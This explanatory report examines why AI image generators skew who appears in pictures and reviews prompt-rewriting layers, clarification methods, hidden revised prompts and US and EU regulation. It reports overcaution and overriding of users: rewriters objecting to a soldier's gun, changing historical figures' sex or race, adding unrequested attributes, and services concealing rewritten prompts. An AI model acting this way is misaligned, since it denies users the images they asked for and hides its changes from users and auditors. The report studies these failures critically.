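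Park and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt with each of eight image models. Four of the models (Qwen-Image, SANA1.5, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) use a language model to process the prompt. The other four (two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two of FLUX.1) use older text encoders with no system prompt. A vision-language model then classified the people in the pictures by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance.

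The skew score measures how far the resulting mix is from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1. It excludes any attribute the prompt specified, so a prompt for a male baker can still count as skewed on age but not on gender. Ten pictures cannot split evenly among seven ethnic categories, so even a balanced model would score above 0. An even split is also a debatable target, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

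The models that use a language model had higher average skew at every level of detail, and Qwen-Image had the highest. Differences between individual models are less certain, because the order changed when Park and colleagues repeated the scoring for six of the eight with other judges and with different age groups.

| Image model | Uses a language model | Judged by InternVL3 | Judged by GPT-4o | With different age groups |
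|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.667 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | No | 0.806 | 0.748 | 0.699 |
| FLUX.1-dev | No | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.688 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext | No | 0.842 | 0.886 | 0.679 |
| SANA1.5 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.685 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.867 | 0.897 | 0.728 |

Qwen-Image still ranked highest each time. SANA1.5 fell behind FLUX.1-Kontext when GPT-4o was the judge, and behind two of the older designs with the new age groups.

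### From the system prompt to the picture

Park and colleagues then looked for the source of the skew in the embeddings that the image generator receives. They measured whether the embedding for each occupation lay closer to words for men or words for women:

$$B = \cos(g_m, o) - \cos(g_f, o)$$

Here $o$ is the embedding for the occupation, $g_m$ is the average embedding of words such as "man" and "he", and $g_f$ is the average for "woman" and "she". If the two cosines were 0.42 and 0.36, $B$ would be 0.06, a slight association with men. The average absolute value of $B$ was consistently smaller when the researchers removed the system prompt. The prompt had therefore strengthened the link between jobs and gender, even though it mentions only things like colours and shapes.

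The language models also wrote out descriptions from the same neutral prompts. These often contained gendered words, which became much rarer when the system prompt was removed. The decoded descriptions are only an indication of what the embedding contains.

Decoded texts and pictures agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would agree by chance. If three-quarters of the texts described men and three-quarters of the pictures showed men, unrelated texts and pictures would agree on gender 62.5% of the time, since $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. The comparison also covered other attributes, and chance agreement could be lower for those with many categories.

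The pictures are the better test, and removing the system prompt hardly changed their skew. The average fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5. For gender alone, SANA1.5's score rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.916. The default instructions affect the text representation, but they explain only a small part of the skew in the pictures. Much of the rest must come from the language model's own associations, the image generator, or both.

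### Why skew can rise with accuracy

The models that use a language model also matched their prompts more closely, and longer prompts increased both the match and the skew. Both can rise together because a model that follows text closely also draws more of what a rewriter adds. If the rewriter describes a credit analyst as a young woman, a model that follows every word will draw only young women, while a less exact model might still draw a few men or older women.

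More detailed text also leaves less room for variation. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has no language model, the skew that InternVL3 measured rose from 0.773 with only an occupation to 0.861 with the expanded prompts. The image model was the same, so the text must have caused the rise. But all ten pictures came from a single expanded prompt. A service that rewrites each request separately might describe a young woman for one user and an older man for the next, so the images across users could be more varied than in this test.

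Part of the apparent accuracy may come from the scoring. Park and colleagues used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to measure how well pictures matched prompts. When Alsudais scored the nationality pictures with CLIP, those with traditional clothing averaged 33.5 and the others 32.8, although no prompt had asked for traditional clothing. Two other scoring models also gave higher scores to pictures with traditional clothing, but with those two the pattern reversed when the text no longer named a country. If automatic scores are higher for stereotyped pictures, a developer who tunes a system to raise those scores may add stereotypes without noticing.

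Comparing the two groups of models cannot show that using a language model caused the greater skew, because the groups also differ in training pictures, size and image generator, and any of these can change who appears. For example, the share of men in Gupta and Brown's pictures changed between versions of Stable Diffusion that did not use a language model to process the prompt. A cleaner experiment would be to train the same image generator twice on the same pictures, once with a language model and once with an older encoder.

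Changing the instructions within one model avoids that problem. Removing them had little effect on the pictures, but skew fell further when Park and colleagues replaced them with an instruction written for each request, a method they call FairPro.

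## Layers that check the request before adding anything

A rewriting layer can check what the user left open in a request for an image of people and add details only there. Researchers have built several such layers since 2024. They differ mainly in how much they leave to a language model, which may answer a few short questions or write a new system prompt for each request.

### Four questions and a random choice

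AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, describe a design they call "GPT-in-the-loop". They placed GPT-4 between the user and Stable Diffusion XL. GPT-4 receives the user's prompt and answers four questions about it:

1. Does the text mention a profession or a social media influencer?
2. Who is the person doing that job?
3. Does the text mention a country, nationality, race or ethnicity?
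4. Is that person female, male or of unknown gender?

If the prompt mentions a job but nothing covered by the third question, the layer inserts a random race. If the gender is unknown, it inserts a random gender. "A firefighter carrying a dog" might become "an Indian female firefighter carrying a dog", while "a Korean nurse" would gain only a gender. The second question lets the layer attach the words to the firefighter and not the dog.

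The effect on pictures of people at work was large.

| Profession | Women, original prompt | Women, with GPT-4 | White people, original prompt | White people, with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.9% | 50.0% | 62.3% | 16.9% |
| Nurse | 99.3% | 49.8% | 64.3% | 16.4% |
| Soldier | 0.0% | 50.1% | 31.1% | 16.5% |
| Sushi chef | 0.8% | 49.7% | 3.3% | 16.8% |

An even split among six racial groups would give each 16.7%. The results came close for most groups, but the share of Latino people ranged from 9% to 18% across professions and the share of Middle Eastern people from 14% to 24%. The software that labelled the faces had trouble recognising Latino people in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures, so some of this gap may be a labelling error.

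An even split of men and women doesn't match the actual workforce in many jobs, and the mismatch could affect what people believe about those jobs. In a survey experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, participants looked at six generated pictures of people in one profession and then estimated what percentage of Americans in that profession were men. Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw three men and three women gave lower estimates, and those who saw six men gave higher ones. Labelling the pictures as AI-generated made no significant difference. If pictures affect beliefs this way, an even split could correct false impressions of some jobs but create them for others.

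### Why a missing attribute may not be open

Like OpenAI's rule for DALL-E 2, this check finds details missing from the sentence, even if the setting or the historical record already makes them clear. "A samurai on horseback" names an occupation but no country or race, so the layer could insert any of the six races. With "a 1943 German soldier", the word "German" would stop the layer from inserting a race, but it could still make the soldier a woman half the time.

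The check can also fail by leaving out an instruction that is needed. "A surgeon in a Brazilian hospital" mentions a country, so the layer would add nothing about race, although Brazil's population is very mixed. Stable Diffusion XL would then use its own default for Brazilian surgeons.

A fifth question could be whether the period, place or role determines what the person looks like. Adding it would make the layer much more useful, but GPT-4 would then need to make the kind of judgment that language models often get wrong. Facts from Wikipedia, which improved DALL-E 3's historical pictures, could help GPT-4 answer it.

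AlDahoul and colleagues suggest extending the method by replacing "profession or a social media influencer" with "person" in the first question. The method would then cover plain requests such as "a human being", but also "a Viking" and "a Founding Father", which the original question might have excluded. The researchers report no tests on historical subjects.

### Four rewriters that had to predict the bias

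Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, tested a design that, unlike a random choice, requires knowledge of the image model's defaults. ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral each received a user's prompt, analysed what bias an image model was likely to show, and wrote up to four new prompts so that each picture could show a different person.

Peinl tried these prompts on three open image models. The table gives Stable Diffusion 3.5's results for 14 occupations. The last column gives the number of occupations for which no picture showed anyone of the under-represented gender.

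| Rewriter | Men | White people | Occupations missing a gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 74.6% | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 53.4% | 41.4% | 1 |
| Claude | 55.9% | 35.3% | 0 |
| Llama | 54.1% | 50.8% | 7 |
| Mistral | 50.9% | 43.8% | 2 |

All four rewriters made the pictures more varied. Llama's overall share of men looks as balanced as ChatGPT's, but half of the occupations in its pictures still showed only one gender. Each row covers only about 57 to 68 people, so small differences between the rewriters mean little.

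A rewriter can choose a different gender mix for each job, which the random draw in GPT-in-the-loop does not do. Most rewriters wrote prompts for two male and two female doctors, but they made at most one of four soldiers a woman, except in one detailed prompt described below. Peinl considers this reasonable because women's real share differs between the two jobs.

The method fails when the rewriter predicts the wrong bias. For "an emotional person", the image models tended to draw women, but none of the four rewriters anticipated this, and they varied the person's emotion, age and ethnicity while doing little about gender. Peinl also describes the results for emotional people as mostly good, so the failure may have been partial. Better reasoning about the request may not fix this problem, because the bias is specific to each image model. A developer could measure a model's defaults and give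 the rewriter the results, but would have to repeat the measurements after each release.

Smaller errors occurred when models analyzed a request well but rewrote it badly. Llama and Mistral often identified a likely bias correctly, then just added the word "diverse". Some rewriters changed a request for a photo of one person into a request for a photo of "a diverse group", without specifying what anyone should look like. For "a thug", Stable Diffusion XL drew four Black people from the original prompt and four white men from Mistral's prompts.

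Peinl also used five historical prompts of the kind that had embarrassed Google. The rewriters handled most of them correctly, but Mistral made three of four English kings female and asked for a person of colour. ChatGPT asked for a female pope, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a Black pope instead. Peinl concludes that such errors are possible but unlikely. But five prompts and four rewriters give only 20 combinations, so two failures would be a high rate for a public service.

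Detailed prompts caused more problems, although they left fewer details for the rewriter to fill in. Peinl took five from a website where people share AI-generated pictures. The rewriters objected to a soldier having a gun, and Mistral turned the soldier into four women. Claude gave a Russian model black skin. An instruction to leave detailed prompts alone might prevent some of this, but Peinl did not test such an instruction.

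The analysis also added about 20 seconds, the time Llama took to write its prompts on the university's hardware. The image model took 14 seconds to draw four pictures, so the total wait rose by 143%. Two smaller language models wrote prompts in 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, but in early tests one of them, Phi-4, failed to anticipate the biases and kept writing "diverse representation" into its prompts, even for pictures of one person.

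### Counting who has already appeared

None of these layers keeps a record of earlier pictures. *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does, designed for a newspaper's picture editor. The editor enters the texts to illustrate and a target number of people from each group. For each text, DALL-E 3 chooses a group and draws a picture. A program then records the group and subtracts one from its target. When a target reaches zero, the program instructs DALL-E 3 to stop using that group.

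Bonna and colleagues tested the idea on 200 invented headlines about career success, none of which mentioned race or gender. Without intervention, 98.5% of DALL-E 3's pictures showed men and about 90% showed white people. Listing "male" and "female" as options reduced the share of men to 71%. Asking for half of each reduced it to 56%, but DALL-E 3 still could not match the requested proportions by itself.

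Counting worked much better. When the researchers asked for 50 pictures split evenly among nine racial groups, they received five or six of each. A request for 90% women produced 45 women and five men. A request for 90% white people produced 40 white people out of 50, five short of the target, although Bonna and colleagues say the targets were met exactly.

When prompts listed race, or race and gender, as options but did not use the counting system, DALL-E 3 drew 93 of 200 pictures as two panels, showing a person before and after success. Both panels should have shown the same person, but sometimes the race or gender changed. In 14 pictures the skin tone changed, always from darker to lighter. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of all 14 changing that way would be about 1 in 16,000.

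The researchers avoided the problem in later tests by asking for one person facing forward. Otherwise, counting might have hidden the stereotype. A picture of a Black janitor who becomes a white school superintendent adds one person to each group's total, so the totals would look balanced even though every such picture would link success with lighter skin.

DebiasPI also depends on an accurate record of which group appears in each picture. The program either prompts DALL-E 3 to report which group it drew or uses separate software to classify the picture, and either method can be wrong. DALL-E 3 also could not produce every appearance. It drew none of the four palest skin shades on a ten-shade scale, even when the targets strongly favoured light skin.

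The system picks groups to fill its remaining targets without checking whether they suit the text. That causes little trouble with invented success stories, which could be about anyone. But if the last text describes a village in medieval Korea and only the target for white people remains unfilled, the program will specify a white person. A public service would also have to count across users, because many request only one picture. One person's picture would then depend on what strangers had requested earlier.

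### FairPro's new instruction for each request

Park and colleagues designed FairPro for image models with a built-in language model, such as Qwen-Image and SANA1.5. It leaves the user's prompt unchanged and replaces the system prompt, in two steps:

$$s_{\text{fair}} = \text{LLM}(p_{\text{meta}}, u), \qquad e = f(u; s_{\text{fair}})$$

In the first step, the language model receives the user's prompt $u$ and a fixed set of directions, $p_{\text{meta}}$. These direct the model to consider what might go wrong if it processed the request under the usual system prompt, such as stereotypes, lack of diversity, and cultural or demographic assumptions. The model then writes a new system prompt, $s_{\text{fair}}$, to address those problems. In the second step, it processes the original request under $s_{\text{fair}}$ and produces the embedding $e$ for the image generator.

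The new system prompt is meant to preserve what the user specified and vary only what the user left open. For "a female data engineer", it should keep the engineer female and allow her age, ethnicity and appearance to differ between pictures.

Park and colleagues tested FairPro on their benchmark of occupation prompts. Lower skew scores mean a more even mix of people.

| Attribute | Qwen-Image, default | Qwen-Image, FairPro | SANA1.5, default | SANA1.5, FairPro |
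|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.925 | 0.816 | 0.906 | 0.771 |
| Age | 0.978 | 0.958 | 0.946 | 0.933 |
| Ethnicity | 0.826 | 0.741 | 0.828 | 0.709 |
| Appearance | 0.878 | 0.859 | 0.823 | 0.745 |
| Average | 0.902 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.790 |

The average fell by about 6% for Qwen-Image and 10% for SANA1.5. Gender and ethnicity improved most, while age hardly changed. FairPro's pictures were still far from an even split, possibly because a single new system prompt produces a single embedding, so pictures made from it differ only because of random noise. By contrast, Peinl's rewriters could describe a different person for each picture.

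The improvement also depends on how the researchers measured it. It held up when GPT-4o judged the pictures, but when they changed the age groups, Qwen-Image's average fell only from 0.728 to 0.727. On a separate set of prompts called TIBET, the average fell from 0.847 to 0.821, while the scores for age and appearance rose slightly.

FairPro had little effect on how well the pictures matched other parts of a prompt. On GenEval, which tests details such as the number, colour and position of objects, Qwen-Image scored 0.877 without FairPro and 0.874 with it. SANA1.5's score fell from 0.785 to 0.784. On prompts that named only an occupation, SANA1.5's CLIP score fell from 0.275 to 0.262. Some of that loss may be harmless, since CLIP can give higher scores to stereotyped pictures.

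FairPro took about 1.6 seconds to write the new system prompt with either model. Generating an image takes around 35 seconds with Qwen-Image and 7 seconds with SANA1.5, so FairPro added 5% to Qwen-Image's total time and 23% to SANA1.5's. This delay will become more noticeable as image models get faster.

Park and colleagues removed the parts of FairPro one at a time to find out which ones mattered. These scores are for prompts that named only an occupation.

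| Instruction | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Written without the user's prompt | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Written without step-by-step analysis | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| Full FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed fairness instruction, which resembles a blanket directive, made the skew worse on both models. A language model wrote it without seeing the request or analyzing possible biases, so a carefully written directive might do better. Still, the comparison supports writing the instruction after the request arrives.

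Park and colleagues also tried changing the user's prompt in a similar way while keeping the default system prompt. This barely reduced the skew for Qwen-Image and slightly increased it for SANA1.5. But one of the rewritten prompts turned "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't specify the doctor's appearance. A rewriter that described different people, as Peinl's better ones did, might have had more effect.

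Park and colleagues report no test of FairPro on historical requests, and their prompts all concern present-day occupations. Under the directions, the language model is to check for a lack of diversity, but not whether the period or place determines who was present. Given "delegates signing the American Constitution in 1787", the model could easily identify the all-white, all-male group as a problem and write an instruction to change it. The directions would also need a question about accuracy, and the test prompts would need to include groups whose make-up is known.

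### Asking the user

A service could avoid guessing by asking what the user wants. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) includes a component that lists the ambiguous parts of a request, with a reason and a question for each. When set to "HIGH", it fills in the missing details itself.

Questions cost time, so the service also has to decide when to ask. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, treat this as a calculation of how much the answer would improve the result. In simplified form, the value of a question is

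$$V = \mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

Here $y$ is a description for the image model, $U(y)$ is how much the user values the result, and $o$ is the user's answer. The first term is the expected value of the best description after asking, and the second is the expected value of the best one without asking.

Suppose a user wants a picture of a firefighter and is equally likely to have a man or a woman in mind. If the right picture scores 1 and the wrong one 0, guessing scores 0.5 on average, and asking the user first adds 0.5. But if nine in ten users would be happy with either, guessing already scores 0.95, so asking everyone adds only 0.05 and mostly interrupts people who don't mind which they get.

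M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%.

Seventy-six people then tried to recreate photographs with the help of either the original or the trained model. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in about 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. Their pictures' similarity to the photographs rose only slightly with either model, by 0.016 on the similarity scale with the trained model and 0.009 with the original. Training also reduced the number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) from about 5,600 to 2,700.

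These times include writing the original request, which was typically 74 words long, so one question about a firefighter would take much less. The participants also had a photograph to match, whereas an ordinary user may not know what they want until someone asks. M R and colleagues did not specifically test questions about race or gender.

Asking users also defeats part of the directive's purpose. The calculation includes only what the individual user wants, while a diversity directive is meant to change the range of people a service shows overall. If most users who want a surgeon ask for a man, the service will satisfy them and still produce mostly male surgeons. Peinl suggests an alternative in which the rewriter produces eight prompts, draws four, and offers the others as suggestions, so that users could see other possibilities without answering a question.

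### Explaining why the directive exists

A developer could also keep a fixed directive but explain its purpose. After "vary the gender and ethnicity of people", the system prompt might add, "The image model tends to show the same kind of person when a request doesn't specify gender or ethnicity. Variety is meant to correct that, not to change people whose appearance is settled by the request or by history." A rewriter that received "delegates signing the Constitution in 1787" could then leave the delegates' gender and ethnicity alone, because varying them would not serve that purpose.

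The nearest evidence on whether giving a reason helps comes from FairPro, in which the language model works out the reason for each instruction itself. Leaving out this step-by-step analysis raised the skew from 0.804 to 0.823 on Qwen-Image and from 0.746 to 0.816 on SANA1.5. This suggests that identifying the problem helps a model write a better instruction. The comparison does not test whether a reason supplied by the developer would help, or whether such a reason would prevent historical errors.

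Peinl's results call for some caution, because Llama and Mistral often identified the likely bias and still wrote poor prompts. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between judgment and final answer in their study of difference awareness.

Adding a reason takes very little computing time, since it lengthens the system prompt by only a few sentences. But a directive with a reason, like any flexible directive, is harder to test than a fixed rule and leaves more room for the rewriter's own stereotypes.

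### Training the aim into the image model

If the image model already produced a suitable range of people, a layer would not have to add one. AlDahoul and colleagues tried this with a modified Stable Diffusion XL called SDXL-Inc. They generated pictures of 21 professions for each combination of six races and two genders, then trained 12 small modules on those pictures. For each new picture, the system runs the image model with one module chosen at random.

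The gender split was nearly even, including for professions and descriptions, such as "intelligent", not used in training. The race results were less even, with many more Middle Eastern than Latino people in most professions. SDXL-Inc also had trouble with more complicated prompts. The face matched the chosen racial group in 87% of pictures of a person with the Eiffel Tower in the background, but in only 60% of pictures of a person with green hair and glasses.

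As AlDahoul and colleagues describe SDXL-Inc, its choice of module doesn't depend on the request. It therefore applies a blanket directive in the image model instead of the prompt, and could misrepresent the delegates of 1787 in the same way. A service would still need to check each request to decide when to use the modules.

Other kinds of training adjust the image model directly. Peinl cites work by Shen and colleagues that reduced a measure of gender bias from 0.60 to 0.32 and one of racial bias from 0.39 to 0.30. OpenAI also planned further training for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025. Its images were already more varied and more historically accurate than DALL-E 3's, so both qualities can improve together, though it is unclear whether training for diversity was responsible.

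Training avoids the delay of a language model's analysis, but the developer needs access to the image model, suitable pictures and computing time. A trained model is also harder to correct than a system prompt, because it may have to be trained and tested again. SDXL-Inc is easier to undo because its modules are separate, though changing how they represent a group would still require new training.

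## Who can see, refuse or regulate the added instructions

Users can overrule a directive only after noticing it, and most users of image services never see the rewritten prompt. Urman and colleagues found that commercial services showed revised prompts to programmers but not on their websites, and that users typically could not turn the rewriting off. Programmers have more control, though how much depends on the company.

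### What programmers can see and switch off

OpenAI returns the revised prompt when a program requests an image through a language model. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". A programmer who wanted the cat to wear the scarf could find the mistake by reading the revised prompt. The guide lists settings for size, quality, file format, compression and background, but none that turns revision off.

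A program can also send its prompt directly to the image model. OpenAI's *Images*, a reference page for programmers, states that the current GPT image models do not return a revised prompt by this route. The prompt probably isn't revised, since OpenAI describes the revised-prompt field as one for models that support revision, though the missing field doesn't prove this. If it isn't revised, anyone who can write a program can use this route to avoid the added instructions.

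Google has let programmers turn off its prompt rewriter by changing one value from "true" to "false". The rewriter is on by default for Imagen 4 and one version of Imagen 3, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a guide to using Imagen through Google's cloud service. Google returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, so someone who writes a 40-word prompt can turn off the rewriting but can't read the rewritten version.

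Google's cloud website also has a "Help me write" button, which displays a longer version of the prompt that the user can edit before inserting it. If this kind of rewriter had a value directive, the user could at least read and delete the resulting words before generating an image.

xAI has moved in the other direction. Urman and colleagues had planned to include its image service in their audit, but around March 2026 the field for the revised prompt began to come back empty. They write that xAI still revises prompts, though outsiders can no longer check this from the field. xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, updated in November 2026, lists options such as the number of images and their shape, and does not mention revision. xAI's *Release Notes* record smaller changes to the image service, including new aspect ratios, but have no entry for the loss of the revised prompts.

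| Route | Revised prompt visible? | Can rewriting be switched off? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through a language model | Yes | No setting listed |
| OpenAI, directly to the image model | No | Probably no rewriting on this route |
| Google's Imagen, through Google Cloud | Only for prompts under 30 words | Yes |
| xAI, through its API | No, since about March 2026 | No setting listed in the overview |
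| Companies' websites | No | Typically not |

Even when users can see the revised prompt, they cannot see the system prompt behind it. A programmer can see that the rewriter described a firefighter as South Asian, but not whether an instruction required it to state an ethnicity.

### Asking the rewriter to leave a prompt alone

OpenAI told programmers in *What's new with DALL·E-3?* that they could not disable DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting in the API "at the moment" but could put instructions to the rewriter in their prompts.

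In the OpenAI forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, someone who said they worked on DALL-E 3 at OpenAI suggested two ways to word a prompt to limit rewriting. For a short prompt, the user should begin "I NEED to test how the tool works with extremely simple prompts" and tell the rewriter to add no detail. For a long prompt, the user only had to state that it already had full detail. Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* recommended the first wording to customers using DALL-E 3 through its Azure cloud service.

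These sentences were requests to a language model, which could ignore them. When Hammad and Sowah added one to "A Doctor", the rewriter still added a sex, an age and an ethnicity. But they had used a version of the wording for long prompts, which said that their two-word request had "full detail". The rewriter may have ignored the sentence because it was plainly false. They quote only this one attempt, and it doesn't test the wording OpenAI recommended for short prompts. A user who tried the recommended wording reported in *Dalle-3 is unusable via API* that it had "worked pretty well".

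Someone who used the workaround to stop DALL-E 3 from adding an ethnicity to a firefighter also had to give up the added detail about the fire station and the light, which DALL-E 3 needed to produce its best pictures. Specifying the firefighter's ethnicity would avoid this, but it doesn't help a user who wants the image model to choose.

### Why it helps to see the revised prompt

Suppose a teacher asks for a picture of the delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention and gets one that includes a Black woman. If the service shows the revised prompt, the teacher can find the words that led to her inclusion, remove them and try again. Otherwise, the teacher has to guess whether the image model made a random mistake, which another attempt might fix, or whether the service will add similar words every time.

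For an auditor, the revised prompt separates two causes that can produce identical pictures. Let $t$ be the share of revised prompts that specify a woman, $f$ the share of those prompts for which the image model draws one, and $d$ the share of the other prompts for which it draws one anyway. The share of pictures showing women is then

$$w = t f + (1 - t)\,d$$

If 40% of the surgeons in a service's images are women, the rewriter may have specified a woman in 40% of the prompts, and the image model drew only men for the rest. Or the rewriter may never have mentioned sex, and the image model drew women 40% of the time. An auditor who has only the images can measure the overall share of women, $w$, but can't tell which of these happened. With the revised prompts, the auditor can also count how often the rewriter specified a woman and how often the image model drew one when the prompt didn't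 specify sex.

The difference matters to whoever has to fix the service, because deleting the directive would remove every woman from the first service's pictures but change nothing in the second's. Urman and colleagues similarly argue that retraining the image model may do little to reduce national stereotypes if the rewriter has already put them into the prompt.

If users can switch rewriting off, an auditor can test its effect more directly by sending the same request with and without it and comparing the pictures. Urman and colleagues had to approximate this by feeding OpenAI's revised prompts to two open image models. Google Cloud's guide lists an off switch for the same version of Imagen 4 that they audited, so a future study could make the comparison within one commercial system, if Google still offers that model.

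Neither the text nor the switch shows whether the rewriter's wording came from a directive or from its training. To find out, an auditor would need to see the system prompt or have the developer run the test without the directive, as xAI did when it traced Grok's antisemitic replies to particular lines.

### Why developers keep the layer on

The companies mostly cite quality and safety as reasons for rewriting prompts. Google warns that switching its rewriter off may make pictures worse and less faithful to the prompt. OpenAI gave the same reason for rewriting prompts to DALL-E 3, which it had trained on long captions. It also used the rewriter to enforce its rules on public figures and brands.

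Microsoft had the firmest policy. Until it retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026, it did not let Azure customers disable or customise the rewriting of their prompts, which *Prompt transformation* called "essential for responsible and high-quality generations". Microsoft also told customers openly that one goal was "more diverse" images. A single system message served this goal, improved the pictures and discouraged requests for forbidden content.

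Putting all these instructions in one message makes it harder to let customers turn them off, because turning off the diversity directive would also turn off the safety guidance. A developer could avoid this by keeping the safety rules fixed and letting customers choose the rest. Microsoft also ran a separate content filter on prompts and pictures, so the rewriter was not its only protection.

These reasons for rewriting prompts don't explain why a service would hide the result. Microsoft and OpenAI both required rewriting for DALL-E 3 and still returned the revised text to programmers. Companies may worry that the text would help people get around their rules or let competitors copy the rewriter, but xAI gives neither reason in its overview or release notes. Before publishing their data, Urman and colleagues considered a similar risk, that others could use the data to reverse-engineer the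 rewriters or provoke stereotyped pictures. They decided that public scrutiny was worth the risk.

In DALL-E 3's system card, OpenAI wrote that automatic rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and conflict with what individual users want. OpenAI expected to help users customise how ChatGPT worked with DALL-E 3, but its current guide for programmers lists no setting for how the rewriter should describe people.

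### Whose values the layer should serve

Some critics of the added instructions object to their aim, and others to their method. President Donald Trump objected to the aim in an executive order of July 2025, where he described "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a threat to reliable AI and counted the manipulation of racial or sexual representation among its effects. Demis Hassabis objected only to the method, calling Google's intention good but its application too blunt. Hammad and Sowah also question the method, asking whether DALL-E 3 was "over-correcting" by drawing so many female pilots.

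Other critics would accept a directive if the company announced it. The programmer who started the forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* had found the added ethnicities by accident. They wanted OpenAI to "explicitly publish it" so that customers could decide whether to use the feature or another image model. Someone replied that customers could already judge the pictures and leave if they disliked them. But a customer can't tell from one picture of a South Asian doctor whether chance or a directive produced it.

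Another participant in the thread defended the practice. They argued that films, dolls and other media had long shown American doctors as white men, and that people absorbed this default, which discouraged everyone else from entering the profession. A model trained on the resulting pictures would continue the cycle, they said, so changing the prompt was "the least bad option" until better training data existed. They accepted that this would sometimes produce oddities such as a South Asian dark elf.

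The argument included the false claim that women had been the majority of American doctors since 2015. Hammad and Sowah cite a figure of 39%. But the defence depends on whether pictures affect what people believe about a job, not on that number. The survey experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues suggests that they do, at least immediately after people see them. The experiment did not test the much larger claim that such beliefs then keep people out of medicine.

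Casey Fiesler's qualified defence of the DALL-E 2 fix points to a difficulty with removing the directive. Because the image model has to show somebody, a company that deletes the directive is choosing the mix of people that the training data and earlier tuning produce. That choice is deliberate if the company has already measured the mix. OpenAI knew the mix for DALL-E 3 because its trial users had received images of mostly white, young and female people.

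OpenAI conceded that its replacement might not match the make-up of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". This helps the critics, because OpenAI can't defend the added attributes as a correction toward the facts when they represent a view about who ought to appear. But the concession doesn't make the original default more accurate, and a user in Lagos or Seoul would find the trial's mostly white people at least as unrepresentative.

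A service can also match its pictures to the user's location, as Adobe reportedly did. Hammad and Sowah found what seemed to be another example when they asked Meta's Emu for a politician through WhatsApp. With a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag, and with a Ghanaian number the flags were Ghanaian. The company still chooses a local default, which uses information the user did not type into the prompt.

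Hammad and Sowah ask whether engineers, company leaders or the public should set the gender ratio. They don't answer, and each option has a weakness. Engineers and executives answer to their employer. A public vote on how to depict surgeons could confirm the majority's stereotypes. Letting each user choose gives up the aim of changing what people generally see. If companies published the directive and let users turn it off, people could argue about the actual instruction instead of inferring it from strange pictures, though this would not settle which default is right.

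### The American order on "woke AI"

Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, responded to the dispute by setting a condition for government contracts. It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for pictures. The order does not name the model, but the description fits Gemini in 2024. It also cites a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups.

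The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

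A rewriting layer's hidden instruction to vary the ethnicity of people in pictures would probably break the second principle as the order's drafters understood it, but the exception might allow the same instruction if users could easily read it. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, so the order does not require them to publish the system prompt.

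The principles are hard to apply to image services. The order defines a language model as one that generates responses in natural language, which describes a rewriter better than the image model behind it. It leaves the budget office to set out what agencies should consider before applying the principles to other kinds of AI. The principle of historical accuracy makes it clear how to depict the delegates of 1787, but not how to depict "a firefighter".

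The second principle also covers only judgments that a developer builds in on purpose. A rewriter that adds snow to every Finnish scene would not break it, nor would an image model that draws nearly everyone as white because of its training data. But a directive written to correct that default might break it. The order therefore restricts deliberate corrections much more than the defaults they are meant to correct.

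The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance in December 2025, as memorandum M-26-04. At a minimum, agencies must obtain from a vendor an acceptable use policy, a document such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad output. They can ask for more detail where they need it. A vendor could meet the minimum without handing over the full text of its system prompt. The memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

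These rules bind agencies and the companies that sell to them. They don't require companies to show anything to ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini users, and documents a company gives an agency need not become public. The rules could still affect ordinary users, because a company may find it simpler to remove a directive everywhere than to keep a separate version for the government.

### Rules in Europe and China

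The European Union's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect. The mark helps viewers recognise a generated picture, but it does not show them any words that a rewriter added to the request.

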